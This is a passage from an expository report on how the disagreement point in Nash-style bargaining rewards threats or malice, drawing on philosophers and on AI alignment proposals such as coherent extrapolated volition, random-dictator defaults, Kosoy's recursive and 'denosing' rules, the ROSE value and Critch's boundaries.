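A does better by not threatening if it knows that B never gives in, and B does better by giving in if it knows that A will follow through. Both combinations are equilibria, so the outcome depends on whose policy adapts to the other's. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it equally plausible that the threatener commits and the target gives in, or that the target's refusal deters the threat, even when the agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly.

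Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's original setting. In their model, two people bargain over many rounds and can act against each other in every round until they agree. There is a small chance that either of them is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan, and a rational bargainer can imitate that type. A bargainer can secure almost the share they would get in Nash's threat model by demanding that share, accepting nothing less and taking the threatened action while waiting. The result requires binding contracts, without which many other divisions remain possible.

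The dispute concerns bargainers, so it doesn't directly apply to a program that maximizes a Nash product. If a designer uses the threat point as the baseline, A gets 67.5 whether or not A would have been willing to hurt B, because the program treats A's threat as if A were committed to carrying it out.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a fair division can depend on threats. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, proposed a way to arbitrate between two neighbors, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other by playing. The method builds on work by Howard Raiffa. As Suppes (1958) explains in a review of the book, the arbitrator calculates the relative advantage each musician can secure if they compete, then recommends the best outcome for both that preserves this advantage.

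These made-up ratings show how the method works when the musicians share a common scale.

| On a given evening | Trumpeter | Pianist |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trumpeter plays | 10 | 4 |
| Only the pianist plays | 4 | 10 |
| Both play | 3 | 0 |
| Neither plays | 0 | 3 |

The musicians' ratings mirror each other, except that the trumpeter prefers noise (both playing) to silence (neither playing) and the pianist prefers silence to noise. If they compete, both play, and the trumpeter's rating of the outcome is 3 points higher than the pianist's. Taking turns keeps that 3-point difference if the trumpeter plays on three evenings out of four. If the trumpeter disliked noise as much as the pianist does, each would get half the evenings.

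Braithwaite gave the trumpeter roughly three evenings in five, using his own figures. He also proposed a common unit for the two musicians' utilities. Suppes welcomed the attempt but doubted that Braithwaite's geometrical argument for the unit would persuade the musicians.

John Rawls used this case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. The trumpeter gets more evenings only because noise bothers him less, which gives him no claim to them. Rawls thought the analysis lacked a morally acceptable status quo or, in this report's terms, that it used the wrong disagreement point. His later book *Justice as Fairness*, quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), requires a fair agreement to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

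Amartya Sen's version of the objection, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), applies even when no one makes a threat. Unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a job, but Sen argues that this doesn't make the outcome desirable. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 100 together, and their fallbacks are 20 and −60. Maximizing the Nash product gives the employer 90 and the worker 10. Each gains 70 from the agreement, but the worker is still poor. Removing threats from the baseline would not answer this objection, because the worker's fallback is low even if the employer does nothing to lower it.

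### Will the parties keep a deal that ignores power?

The usual reply is that people won't keep an agreement that gives them less than their power could win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that bargainers are unlikely to accept a deal they don't expect the others to keep. It also describes David Gauthier's attempt, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), to show that rational people would comply with the agreement they would have made. If morality is a set of rules from which everyone benefits, as some writers hold, those rules may even have to reflect bargaining power, because the powerful would otherwise have no reason to follow them. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) similarly predict that players who can pay each other will divide the largest total payoff according to their power to threaten.

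The reply is right that a deal must give each party at least what it could get by leaving. A would reject a deal that gave it 25, because it can earn 30 alone. But this doesn't show that A must receive 67.5. If a designer imposes an even split, A gets 50 by keeping to it, 30 by leaving and 25 by leaving and hurting B. A has no reason to break the agreement unless it expects B to respond by offering more. To keep A from leaving, the designer only has to require that A get at least 30, without subtracting a disagreement payoff in the objective.

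An even split is harder to sustain when the parties meet repeatedly and can hurt each other between agreements, as in Abreu and Pearce's model. During a standoff, A would earn 25 a round and B would lose 10, so A could hold out longer. If the system can't prevent such behavior, its designer may have to give the party with the stronger threat a larger share. When the system controls everything the parties can do, like a scheduler that divides bandwidth on a single link, no party can carry out a threat, so the designer doesn't need to reward the ability to make one.

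## Defaults for an AI that acts for many people

Some researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI should choose outcomes by bargaining among everyone's values. Such an AI would calculate the bargain itself and could stop people from hurting each other, so threats to act outside the agreement would have little force. The disagreement point can still introduce harm, because some people want others to suffer. If the default is what those people would do with the AI's power, everyone else's fallback includes that suffering.

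### Random dictator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, describes one such proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would do what living humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act where most of these idealized people agree. For disagreements, he turns to the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for one person torn between moral theories. The model lets a small group spend its influence on what it cares about most. Vegans, for example, could protect animals without controlling the AI, because few other people would gain much from hurting animals.

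Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, calls this version Parliamentarian CEV. It works as follows:

1. Each person gets a delegate, who represents that person's idealized values.
2. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do.
3. While they negotiate, they assume that a lottery over the votes will decide the matter, although it won't.

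The imaginary lottery leads a majority to compromise, because an ignored minority might win the draw. The disagreement point is then a random-dictator default, like the one Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered for moral theories.

Cederborg's objection concerns a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. Suppose there are 99 heretics and one fanatic. A good future is worth 1 to each heretic, a lesser punishment −50 and the maximum punishment −10,000. Without an agreement, each heretic faces a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment, which is worth about −99 on average. Every heretic's delegate would therefore rather accept the lesser punishment. The fanatic's delegate also prefers a certain lesser punishment to a 1% chance of the maximum. This can happen however terrible the lesser punishment is,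 provided that the AI can think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1% of people are trolls who would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. An ordinary person's fallback is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so ordinary people would let the trolls have all the world's resources in return for not creating Hell. Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

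The example shows what ordinary people would accept, which can be much worse than what a Nash product would give them. Let f be the fraction of trolls, H how bad Hell is for everyone else, and s the share of resources that goes to the trolls. Suppose that ordinary people all want the same future, so each has a utility of 1 − s. A troll has a utility of s, or 1 if Hell is created. The fallbacks are (1 − f) − fH for an ordinary person and f for a troll. An ordinary person's gain and a troll's gain always add up to fH. Each group's weight in the product is its share of the population, so the trolls get their fallback plus a fraction f of that surplus:

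s = f + f² × H, up to a maximum of 1

With 1% trolls, the formula gives these results.

| How bad Hell is | An ordinary person's fallback | Resources that go to the trolls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 11% |
| 5,000 | −49.01 | 51% |
| 9,900 or more | −98.01 or lower | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's figures, the trolls get 2% of the resources, twice their share of the population. They would get everything if Hell were at least 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good. Rarer trolls gain much less because the formula squares f, their share of the population. If they were one in a million, they would get everything only if Hell were about a trillion times as bad as Heaven is good.

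Cederborg imagines a lesser punishment in which the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic to care about and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years, so H has no obvious ceiling. Critics reply that sincere fanatics are very rare, that few people would still want eternal torture after the idealization, and that a superintelligence could create minds that enjoy happiness as intensely as they suffer, so the worst outcomes would outweigh the best ones by less. These replies reduce f or H. Cederborg answers that, whatever group the AI serves, the lottery gives the largest advantage to the member who most wants to hurt others.

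### Threats and sincere wishes

The note limits the problem to people who want the harm "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". If the AI knows what people really want, a random-dictator default doesn't reward threats made only as a tactic. In the earlier example, A's ability to commit to hurting B moved the split of 100 units to 67.5/32.5. Under a random dictator, whoever wins the draw takes all 100 and has no reason to hurt the other, so both fallbacks are 50 and A's ability to hurt B doesn't affect the split.

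Some people would threaten harm only to gain leverage, but a fanatic who wins the draw would hurt others for its own sake. Both kinds of harm lower other people's fallbacks, and they call for different remedies. If the AI never gives in to threats, people have no reason to make them for leverage, so the designer can calculate each fallback from what people would do if they didn't expect a bargain. That doesn't help with a fanatic, who would still choose to hurt others. The designer has to use a default that gives the fanatic no power over others, or stop counting some of the fanatic's preferences. For example, Cederborg's modified rule ignores hostile preferences about a person unless that person agrees to count them.

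Arbital also describes the possibility of leaving some people out. The idealized selves of the people who contributed to the AI project would vote on the result of everyone's CEV. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate without anyone who would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The justification is that people who think it acceptable to act unilaterally can't complain when others unilaterally exclude them.

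The distinction can become less clear over time. As with the equilibrium baseline, a group can gain by changing its preferences before the bargain, for example by raising its children to hate its rivals.

### No superintelligence

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Davidad, 2023) also uses a random dictator, but for a more limited kind of AI. It proposes keeping a superintelligence contained and using only the plans it produces for bounded tasks, after checking them against formal safety requirements. The people affected would each submit their own requirements, and the system would look for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". When Cederborg raised the fanatics objection, Davidad explained that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. No dictator could choose to torture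 heretics, because that would leave the heretics worse off than in that world.

This rules out the worst outcomes, but people can still get less because someone is hostile to them. One reader gave an example in which nine heretics and a fanatic can share 20 new cakes. The heretics want only cake for themselves. The fanatic also wants cake, but minds each cake a heretic receives as much as losing one. To be no worse off than without the AI, the fanatic must get at least as many cakes as the heretics do in total. If a heretic wins the draw, the heretic takes 10 cakes and the fanatic gets the other 10, which only make up for the heretic's 10. If the fanatic wins, the fanatic takes all 20.

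On average, the draw is worth 1 to each heretic and 2 to the fanatic. Giving each heretic one cake and the fanatic 11 is worth exactly the same to each of them, and no alternative would make everyone better off. If the fanatic didn't mind heretics having cake, each of the ten people would get two cakes. The fanatic's hostility halves each heretic's share without making the fanatic any better off.

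In this example, cake can compensate the fanatic, but Cederborg argues that some people would not accept any compensation. Suppose Gregg and Jeff are committed to punishing heretics, and their religions differ so much that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any change that makes anybody's life better is then worse for Gregg or Jeff. No Pareto improvements remain, so two people out of billions can stop the AI from acting at all.

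Even someone who doesn't want anyone's life to be worse than it is now can make it impossible for an AI to benefit everyone. Bob might believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world whose fate is decided by an unethical AI is worse than a world without powerful AI. If Bob won't trade this belief for any benefit, and one heretic refuses to be punished, no possible AI would be better for both of them than having none.

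The reader who proposed the cake example at first put the chance that such beliefs would rule out every improvement at about 20%, reasoning that the beliefs might not survive idealization and that the AI might find a plan that respects them, such as building many limited AIs, none of which decides the world's fate. Cederborg replied that building those AIs would decide the world's fate. The reader then accepted that a single person like Bob rules out every improvement on a world without superintelligence, and suggested measuring from a world where the AI exists but does nothing, so that its existence would no longer count against every plan. Cederborg answered that another person might regard an AI that never acts as harmless, and object as soon as it acts. The reader found this objection weaker than Bob's, but agreed that people who want others to suffer make it very likely that no improvements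 remain.

If everyone would accept some compensation for what they object to, improvements on the default may exist, but the most hostile people can claim much of the gain. If even a few people have objections that no compensation would overcome, the result is the default itself. The default also protects only the people who take part in the bargain. If Bob bargains with an altruist who cares about average well-being, and the heretics have no say, the two can agree to make other people's lives much better and the heretics' lives much worse.

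### Everyone dead, or nobody existing

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has considered a default in which everyone dies. It is a natural choice if the likely alternative to a well-aligned AI is one that kills everybody. This default guarantees that nobody gets an outcome they consider worse than death, so a fanatic can't use the prospect of eternal torture to extract concessions.

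But "better than death" is a weak guarantee. Kosoy points out that a Nash product could still treat a notorious person badly if millions of people wanted it to. Suppose that person could have a life worth 100, where death is worth 0. A million other people also have lives worth 100, and each would gain 0.01 if the notorious person's life were reduced to one barely worth living. The Nash product is then largest when the notorious person's life is worth about 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Kosoy thinks does better here, leaves that life worth about 99.99, because it gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain. The harm under the Nash product comes from the number of people with a mild preference and from a default so low that a miserable life still counts as a gain.

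A slightly different default is a world in which no humans exist. Kosoy rejects it because one person who prefers an empty world could veto every other outcome. If this person loses one unit of utility for everyone who is alive, every world with people in it is worse for them than the default. If the default is today's world, the same person can't block a plan that makes people's lives better without changing how many are alive. Kosoy notes that most defaults are open to a similar veto, and has proposed a construction that calculates each person's fallback from bargains among smaller groups.

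Kosoy also suggests excluding outliers when the AI serves everyone, since some people's values may leave no acceptable bargain. Outliers are hard to define, however. A rule that excluded anyone willing to accept human extinction would also exclude altruists who fear that the future will contain enormous suffering, and people who have concluded after long reflection that it is wrong to create new lives.

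### Deep Democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes aligning artificial general intelligence to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". John presents this as the next-best option for people who can't align AI to their own values or think it would be wrong to do so. If everyone tried to align AI to their own values, they could end up in a destructive race. Under majority voting, 51% of people can ignore everyone else. Deep Democracy would take account of both how many people care about something and how much, so an unusual value would still get some place in the future.

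The post leaves the method open. In the discussion, John favored something like Nash bargaining, in which people rate outcomes from 1 to 10 and the AI picks the outcome with the highest product of ratings. Multiplying the ratings directly sets the disagreement point at zero, which is just below the lowest possible rating and doesn't correspond to any actual event.

A bounded scale gives fanatics very little power. If 99 people rate the maximum punishment 1 and a fanatic rates it 10, the product of the ratings is 10. A good future that the 99 rate 10 and the fanatic rates 1 has a product of 10⁹⁹. Nobody can rate an outcome below 1, however bad it is, so fear of something worse can't lower anyone's fallback.

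With a disagreement point of zero, the AI can choose an outcome in which someone suffers terribly. Suppose that in one outcome the AI tortures one person, who rates it 1, while 99 others rate it 10. In another, all 100 people are well off and rate it 9. The first product is 10⁹⁹ and the second is 9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵, so the AI chooses the torture. If each person rates their present life 5 and the AI uses that rating as their disagreement point, it can't choose the torture, because the victim would be worse off than now.

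Subtracting present ratings brings back the problem that people who like the default gain disproportionate power. A researcher who had worked on a moral parliament that used Nash bargaining told John that it had this problem and that its results were very sensitive to the choice of default. A default of no future would favor people who think humanity should die out, and a default of continuing as we are would favor people who want nothing to change.

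John agreed that defaults were a problem, especially with many people and many options, and had not thought much about which to choose. John expected that designers would have to sacrifice some people's interests or some desirable property of the method, and cared more about giving extra weight to the people who gain least than about any particular setup. But John acknowledged that unless everyone does at least as well as the default, some people would no longer have a reason to take part. Several defaults could therefore serve the aim of Deep Democracy, and each would favor a different group.

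### Reporting values to the AI

A designer can decide which event counts as disagreement, but how bad that event is for each person depends on the person's values. If the AI learns those values by asking, people can move the disagreement point by lying about them.

Suppose two people share 100 units and the default is that both die, which each truly values at zero. If A claims that any share below 60 would be worse than death, A gets 80 instead of 50, just as a network user gains by overstating a minimum rate. If B makes the same claim, no split is acceptable to both, and both die. Kosoy proposed giving each person an AI "lawyer" that argues for them as well as possible, so that people have no reason to lie to their own lawyers and skilled liars gain no advantage. A critic pointed out that the lawyers would still exaggerate, which would leave some chance of total failure. With a milder default,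 failure would be less bad, so the lawyers would exaggerate more.

Under a random-dictator default, ordinary people gain by understating how much they would suffer in Hell, because greater suffering there lowers their fallback. In the example with 1% trolls, if everyone else claimed that Hell was only 100 times as bad as Heaven was good, when it was really 5,000 times as bad, the trolls' share would fall from 51% to 2%. The AI would then have a false record of how much people fear torture.

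Trolls, by contrast, have an incentive to pretend they want Hell, even if they don't wish to hurt anybody. This would lower the others' fallbacks as much as a sincere wish would. The random-dictator default therefore excludes threats only if the AI can tell what people really want. Kosoy's suggestions include reading values from a digital copy of a person's mind, reliable lie detection, and using data from before people had any reason to deceive the AI, but none of these would help against a fanatic who sincerely wants Hell.

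### Is the default the real problem?

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) argues that changing the default is not enough. Without the imaginary lottery, delegates would decide by majority vote, and a united 51% could do anything to the other 49%, even if the majority only mildly preferred to hurt them. But this problem comes from majority voting, which a Nash product with a different default doesn't need.

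Dropping bargaining altogether can also give one person control. An AI could scale everyone's utilities to have the same variance and maximize the total, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer for moral theories. Cederborg considers a person who gives one option the highest possible value and every other option the lowest. If there are 10²⁰ options, scaling makes this person's favorite about 10 billion units better than anything else. If ordinary people find half the options good and half bad, their good options are only 2 units better than their bad ones, so the single-minded person can outvote nearly 5 billion of them. Cederborg thinks this problem is unlikely to arise between moral theories, because one person rarely believes in theories that value making things worse by each other's standards.

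Cederborg claims more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants will adopt wishes about each member that the member can't control. In one example, everyone except Dave wants him to stop liking to crack his knuckles, and the AI can change this without side effects. An AI that serves the group would make the change. An AI that maximizes a Nash product measured from the status quo would not, because the change would make Dave worse off than his baseline. But the same baseline lets Gregg and Jeff block every improvement, so a designer who wants to protect Dave without giving them a veto has to treat wishes about one's own life differently from wishes about someone else's.

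In the comments on *a problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one reader doubted that anyone would give the first highly capable AIs goals like these, because developers would find it easier to build AI that follows instructions and would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that an AI that follows instructions could later help build one that acts for all of humanity, which is the order Arbital recommends for CEV. Whoever controlled the earlier AI might have to choose a default quickly, before losing power to people with different values, and could adopt one whose flaws nobody had found.

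## Methods meant to keep threats out of the disagreement point

Fixing every baseline at a number such as zero keeps both threats and sincere wishes to hurt others out of the disagreement point, but that number may have little to do with what the parties could get without an agreement. Several researchers have tried to derive the baseline from the parties' situation without giving anyone a reason to become more dangerous.

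Most of these methods can be tested on the example in which A and B earn 100 together or 30 each alone, and A can hurt B by 40 while losing 5 itself. If A can commit to that threat, it gets 67.5 of the 100. A method that gives A nothing for its ability to do harm should return the split to 50/50. In a harder version of the test, A gains 1 from hurting B instead of losing 5.

### Falling back on an equilibrium

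In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor proposes a fallback that each party would actually choose if talks failed. The parties settle on a correlated equilibrium, then split the surplus over it equally. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each party, and no party gains by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case with no shared signal.

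Correlated equilibria have practical advantages. Computers can find one quickly, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. Any lottery between two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the possible fallbacks form a convex set.

When the disagreement point is an equilibrium, A and B split 50/50 if hurting B lowers A's payoff by 5, but A gets 70.5 if hurting B raises A's payoff by 1, as in the case of the factory and the river. The change is abrupt, since A gets 50 if the harm lowers its payoff by 0.01 and about 70 if the harm raises it by 0.01. A party therefore gains a lot by acquiring, or faking, a very slight preference for harming the other.

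A game can also have many equilibria. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

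Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so conceding is never part of an equilibrium. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, which the players could share if they can pay each other. If the fallback is the equilibrium in which player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, they split the total 6 and 2. If they swap roles, the split is 2 and 6, and if a coin toss decides who swerves, it is 4 and 4. The choice of equilibrium can move half the total from one player to the other, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one.

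With more than two parties, Diffractor would average each party's contribution over all the groups it could join, as the Shapley value does. That requires a value for every group, and a group's value depends on whether the parties outside it cooperate, fight each other or act alone. The equilibrium idea doesn't determine which of these to assume.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), removes the abrupt change. It is easiest to see when only one party, Bob, can act and the other, Alice, can only pay. Suppose Bob can choose between two actions:

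- X, worth 40 to Bob and 10 to Alice
- Y, worth 30 to Bob and 60 to Alice

Left alone, Bob chooses X. Y has the larger total, so Alice pays Bob 10 to choose Y, which leaves Bob with 40 and Alice with 50. Bob gets the most he could have had without a payment, and Alice gets the rest of the largest total.

If Bob had a third action worth 35 to him and −100 to Alice, the coco value, which rewards threats, would give Bob 112.5 and Alice −22.5. The ROSE value would stay at 40 and 50, because the new action doesn't raise the most that Bob can get for himself.

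In this one-sided case, Diffractor proves that no other rule satisfies five conditions. Nobody gets less than their maximin payoff, the parties reach the largest total, duplicate actions change nothing, extra actions never hurt Bob, and the power to destroy utility for no benefit has no effect. The proof runs as follows:

1. Start with a game in which Bob can press a button that pays both parties their ROSE values, or take any of his original actions that give Alice at least hers. Each party can secure its ROSE value, and the two values use up the largest total, so each gets exactly that.
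2. Let Bob destroy any amount of either party's utility. By the last condition, nothing changes.
3. Add the rest of Bob's original actions. Bob could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the button and destroying some utility, so these are duplicates and nothing changes.
4. Remove the button and the power to destroy. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than before, but he can still secure the same amount by choosing his favorite action. His payoff stays the same, and so does Alice's.

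When both parties can act, each gets a turn at going first. Let S_A be the most that A can extract by committing to a strategy and paying B just enough to respond in the way that maximizes the total. For each of A's strategies, this is the largest total B's responses allow, minus the most B could get for itself. With S_B defined in the same way and T as the largest total,

A gets T/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

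and B gets the remainder. The formula has the same shape as Nash's result for threats, but it compares what the parties can extract instead of how far each can get ahead of the other.

Suppose the joint work in the test case pays A and B 50 each directly, so each can extract 50. If A also hurts B, the most B could get for itself falls by 40, but the total falls by 45, so A can extract only 45. A therefore does best by committing to leave B alone, and the split is 50/50. If hurting B instead earned A 1, A could extract 51 and B could extract 49, so A would get 51. B would in effect give A the 1 that A would have gained from the harm, whereas A gains 20.5 under an equilibrium fallback.

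Diffractor blamed the coco value's treatment of threats on the axiom that an additional action never lowers a party's value. The ROSE value gives up this axiom. It still holds for the party that goes first, but an additional action can lower a party's value when the other goes first.

The proposal doesn't stop every kind of threat. Suppose the joint work could also run on terms that pay A 80 and B 20, and A develops a way to hurt B by 40 only if B refuses those terms. B's best response is then to accept 20, so A can extract 80. Under the proposal, A ends up with 65 and B with 35. A's gain doesn't depend on the size of the harm, though. If A could hurt B by 400, A would still get 65, whereas the same harm used as an unconditional threat under Nash's model would give A 247.5.

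The rule also gives little to a party whose only power is to withhold something. One reader of Diffractor's proposal described a baker who has baked a loaf and can either sell it to Alice or throw it away. If the loaf is worth $4 to Alice and nothing to the baker, the Nash product sets the price at $2. ROSE sets it at about a cent, because throwing the loaf away would bring the baker nothing. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the ingredients, when refusing to bake would still save money.

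Diffractor took two attempts to extend the rule to larger groups. In the first, each possible group bargained against everyone else, and each party received its average contribution. Diffractor tested this on a house with a bomb that explodes unless somebody pays it a dollar, treating the bomb as a party that loses 1 unit if it doesn't explode. Almost every group would rather have the bomb on the other side and let that side pay the dollar, so the bomb received close to −1, even though it could have gotten 0 by exploding. The final version averages what each party can extract over every possible order of the parties, which guarantees each at least its maximin payoff.

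If the parties can't pay each other, a ROSE point is a point on the frontier where both fall equally far short of the most they could claim while leaving the other at its baseline. The shortfalls are compared using the frontier's exchange rate at that point. On the quarter circle with both baselines at zero, the ROSE point is (0.71, 0.71), the same as the Nash solution. If party 1's baseline falls to −10, the Nash solution moves to about (0.10, 0.995), but the ROSE point doesn't move because neither party's largest claim has changed. Raising party 1's baseline to 0.5 reduces party 2's largest claim to 0.87 and moves the ROSE point to about (0.80, 0.60).

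The disagreement point therefore matters only as a cap on what the other party can ask for, and making it worse for one party doesn't weaken that party's position unless the cap changes. But some problems have several ROSE points, and the parties would have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor suggests repeating the procedure on that smaller bargaining problem, using each round's worst result as the floor for the next, but has not proved that this works.

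### Leaving out one person at a time

Vanessa Kosoy's recursive rule, designed for an AI that serves many people, uses no equilibrium and no maximin payoff. It finds each person's fallback by solving smaller versions of the same problem:

1. For one person, the best outcome is whatever that person likes most.
2. For a larger group, imagine a world without one of its members and find the best outcome for the rest. Record how good that outcome is for every member of the full group, including the missing one. Repeat this for each member.
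3. Set each person's fallback at the lowest value recorded for them.
4. Maximize the Nash product of the gains over these fallbacks.

Taking the lowest value guarantees that at least one possible outcome leaves everybody no worse off than their fallback.

Kosoy designed the rule to withstand people with extreme preferences. Suppose S is selfish and gets 1 for existing and 0 otherwise, while M is a misanthrope who loses 1 for every person who exists, including M. In the world without M, S exists, so S gets 1 and M gets −1. In the world without S, M prefers not to exist either, so both get 0. The fallbacks are therefore 0 for S and −1 for M.

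If S exists with probability p, S gets p and M gets −p. Relative to a disagreement point of 0 for S and −1 for M, their gains are p and 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so the rule gives S an even chance of existing. If the disagreement point were an empty world, M could insist on that outcome.

With n selfish people and one misanthrope, all n exist in the world without M, so M's fallback is −n. Each selfish person's fallback is 0, from the world that leaves them out. If each exists with probability p, the product is

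pⁿ × n(1 − p)

which is largest at p = n/(n + 1). With 99 selfish people, each exists with 99% probability. The misanthrope's influence shrinks as the group grows, but it never disappears.

In the test case, suppose not existing is worth 0. In the world without A, nobody can hurt B, and in the world without B, A has nobody to hurt. Both fallbacks are 0, so the split is 50/50 even if hurting B would earn A 1 unit.

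One critic objected that a procedure shouldn't treat the disappearance of real people as acceptable. Kosoy replied that the rule includes such outcomes as options but selects them only when enough people want them strongly enough. Kosoy also described a version in which everyone still exists, but the AI ignores one person's preferences at a time. That version lets some harm back into the disagreement point. If the AI served only A, and hurting B earned A 1 unit, A would take all 100 units and hurt B, leaving B with −40. The fallbacks would then be 0 for A and −40 for B, and the split would be 70/30 in A's favor.

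Applying the rule exactly also requires finding the best outcome for every possible subgroup. A group of thirty people has more than a billion subgroups, so applying it to all of humanity would require an approximation.

### Bargaining twice

In another of Kosoy's proposals, people bargain first without their preferences about one another's lives, and the result becomes the disagreement point for a second bargain that includes those preferences. Kosoy calls the first step "denosing", because it removes nosy preferences. Each person's utility can depend on three things: that person's own experiences, other people's experiences, and facts that nobody can observe directly. If these are x_i, x' and y, the denosed utility of person i is

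the largest value of u_i(x_i, x', y) over all possible x'

In other words, the AI assumes that everyone else's experiences are exactly what person i would like them to be. Nothing that happens to other people can then change person i's utility, so person i has no reason to spend influence on it. The procedure is:

1. Maximize the product of the denosed gains, starting from a baseline in which everyone dies.
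2. Work out how good the result is for each person by their real preferences.
3. Use those values as the disagreement point and bargain again with the real preferences.

Kosoy illustrates the problem this procedure solves with the example of a notorious person. An ordinary Nash product with death as the disagreement point leaves that person a life barely worth living, because a million others each gain slightly from the person being badly off. In the first round of Kosoy's procedure, each of the million counts that gain as already received, so the notorious person can keep a good life without making anyone else worse off. In the second round, that good life is the notorious person's fallback, and the million can't make it worse without offering something in return.

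The procedure also gives A and B 50 each. The first round starts from death, which A's ability to hurt B can't make worse. In the second round, A's gain of 1 from hurting B is too small to compensate B for losing 40.

The second round lets people act on their preferences about each other's lives. Suppose the AI gives Alice and Bob each a private world. Alice's contains something that raises her utility by 1 and lowers Bob's by 5, and Bob's contains something that does the reverse. The first round leaves both in place. In the second, Alice and Bob agree to remove both, and each gains 4.

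A critic raised the case of a person who wants their own experiences to contain an exact copy of somebody else suffering. If the AI counts the copy as part of that person's experience, it can grant the wish in the first round. The suffering then becomes part of the disagreement point, and the copied person can't undo it in the second round. If the AI instead treats the copy as the other person, it would have to give the copy a good life, so the person who wanted to experience the suffering would experience a happy copy.

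Kosoy hopes that a mathematical theory of which computations are happening could exclude the running of other people's minds from anyone's preferences. The critic doubted that this would cover preferences that describe people indirectly, such as a wish to watch whoever suffers because of the bargain. Kosoy accepts that it is still unclear whether such a theory can work.

Preferences about things nobody can observe, such as those based on the belief that any world shaped by an AI is evil, also remain after the first round. Kosoy suggests removing them only for people with extreme views, since removing everyone's would leave the AI no basis for deciding such matters. The designer would then have to define who counts as extreme, which is as hard as defining outliers.

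### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's modified rule, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, discards some preferences altogether. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if one of these conditions holds:

- it counts as concern for Steve's well-being
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account

The same rule protects everybody else. It filters preferences instead of forbidding particular outcomes because a clever AI that wants to hurt somebody could find ways around its constraints, as Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*.

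Cederborg's rule removes the leverage that a random-dictator default gives fanatics. In the earlier example, with 1% trolls and a Hell 5,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the trolls got 51% of all resources. Under the rule, a troll who wins the draw can take the resources but can't make the AI torture anyone, so the trolls' share falls to 1%, their share of the population.

Cederborg's rule excludes malice but not harm that is a side effect of self-interest, so the result in the test case depends on why hurting B earns A 1 unit. If A enjoys B's suffering, the AI ignores that preference, the fallbacks stay at 30 each and the split is 50/50. If A is the factory by the river, its preference is about its own costs, so the rule doesn't apply and A still gets 70.5 with the equilibrium as the disagreement point.

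The rule's effect depends largely on which preferences count as being "about" Steve. Someone may want a world without heresy without having a particular heretic in mind, or may sincerely believe that punishment is good for a heretic's soul. Cederborg writes that any common-sense reading of the terms removes the threat of maximum punishment. But the rule describes a large family of designs, and Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable AI. The rule also leaves the choice of disagreement point open, because people who agree about how to treat each other still have to divide resources.

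### Boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch starts from a different problem in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022): a fallback isn't a fixed number if the other party can change it. In his example, one side in a business negotiation makes an unacceptable threat, and the other side might go to the police instead of going home. The threatener's payoff without a deal therefore depends on what happens during the talks. A fallback is stable only if something protects it, such as a home that people can return to.

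Critch proposes using such protections to identify the disagreement point. A boundary in this sense separates a living system from its surroundings, like a person's skin, a fence around a yard or a national border. The designer asks three questions in order, moving to the next only if the answer is no:

1. Does a physically strong boundary already separate the parties?
2. Does a social convention protect the boundary?
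3. Would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries if they had decided before knowing which party they would be?

If any answer is yes, each party's fallback is what it can do with its own resources inside its own boundary.

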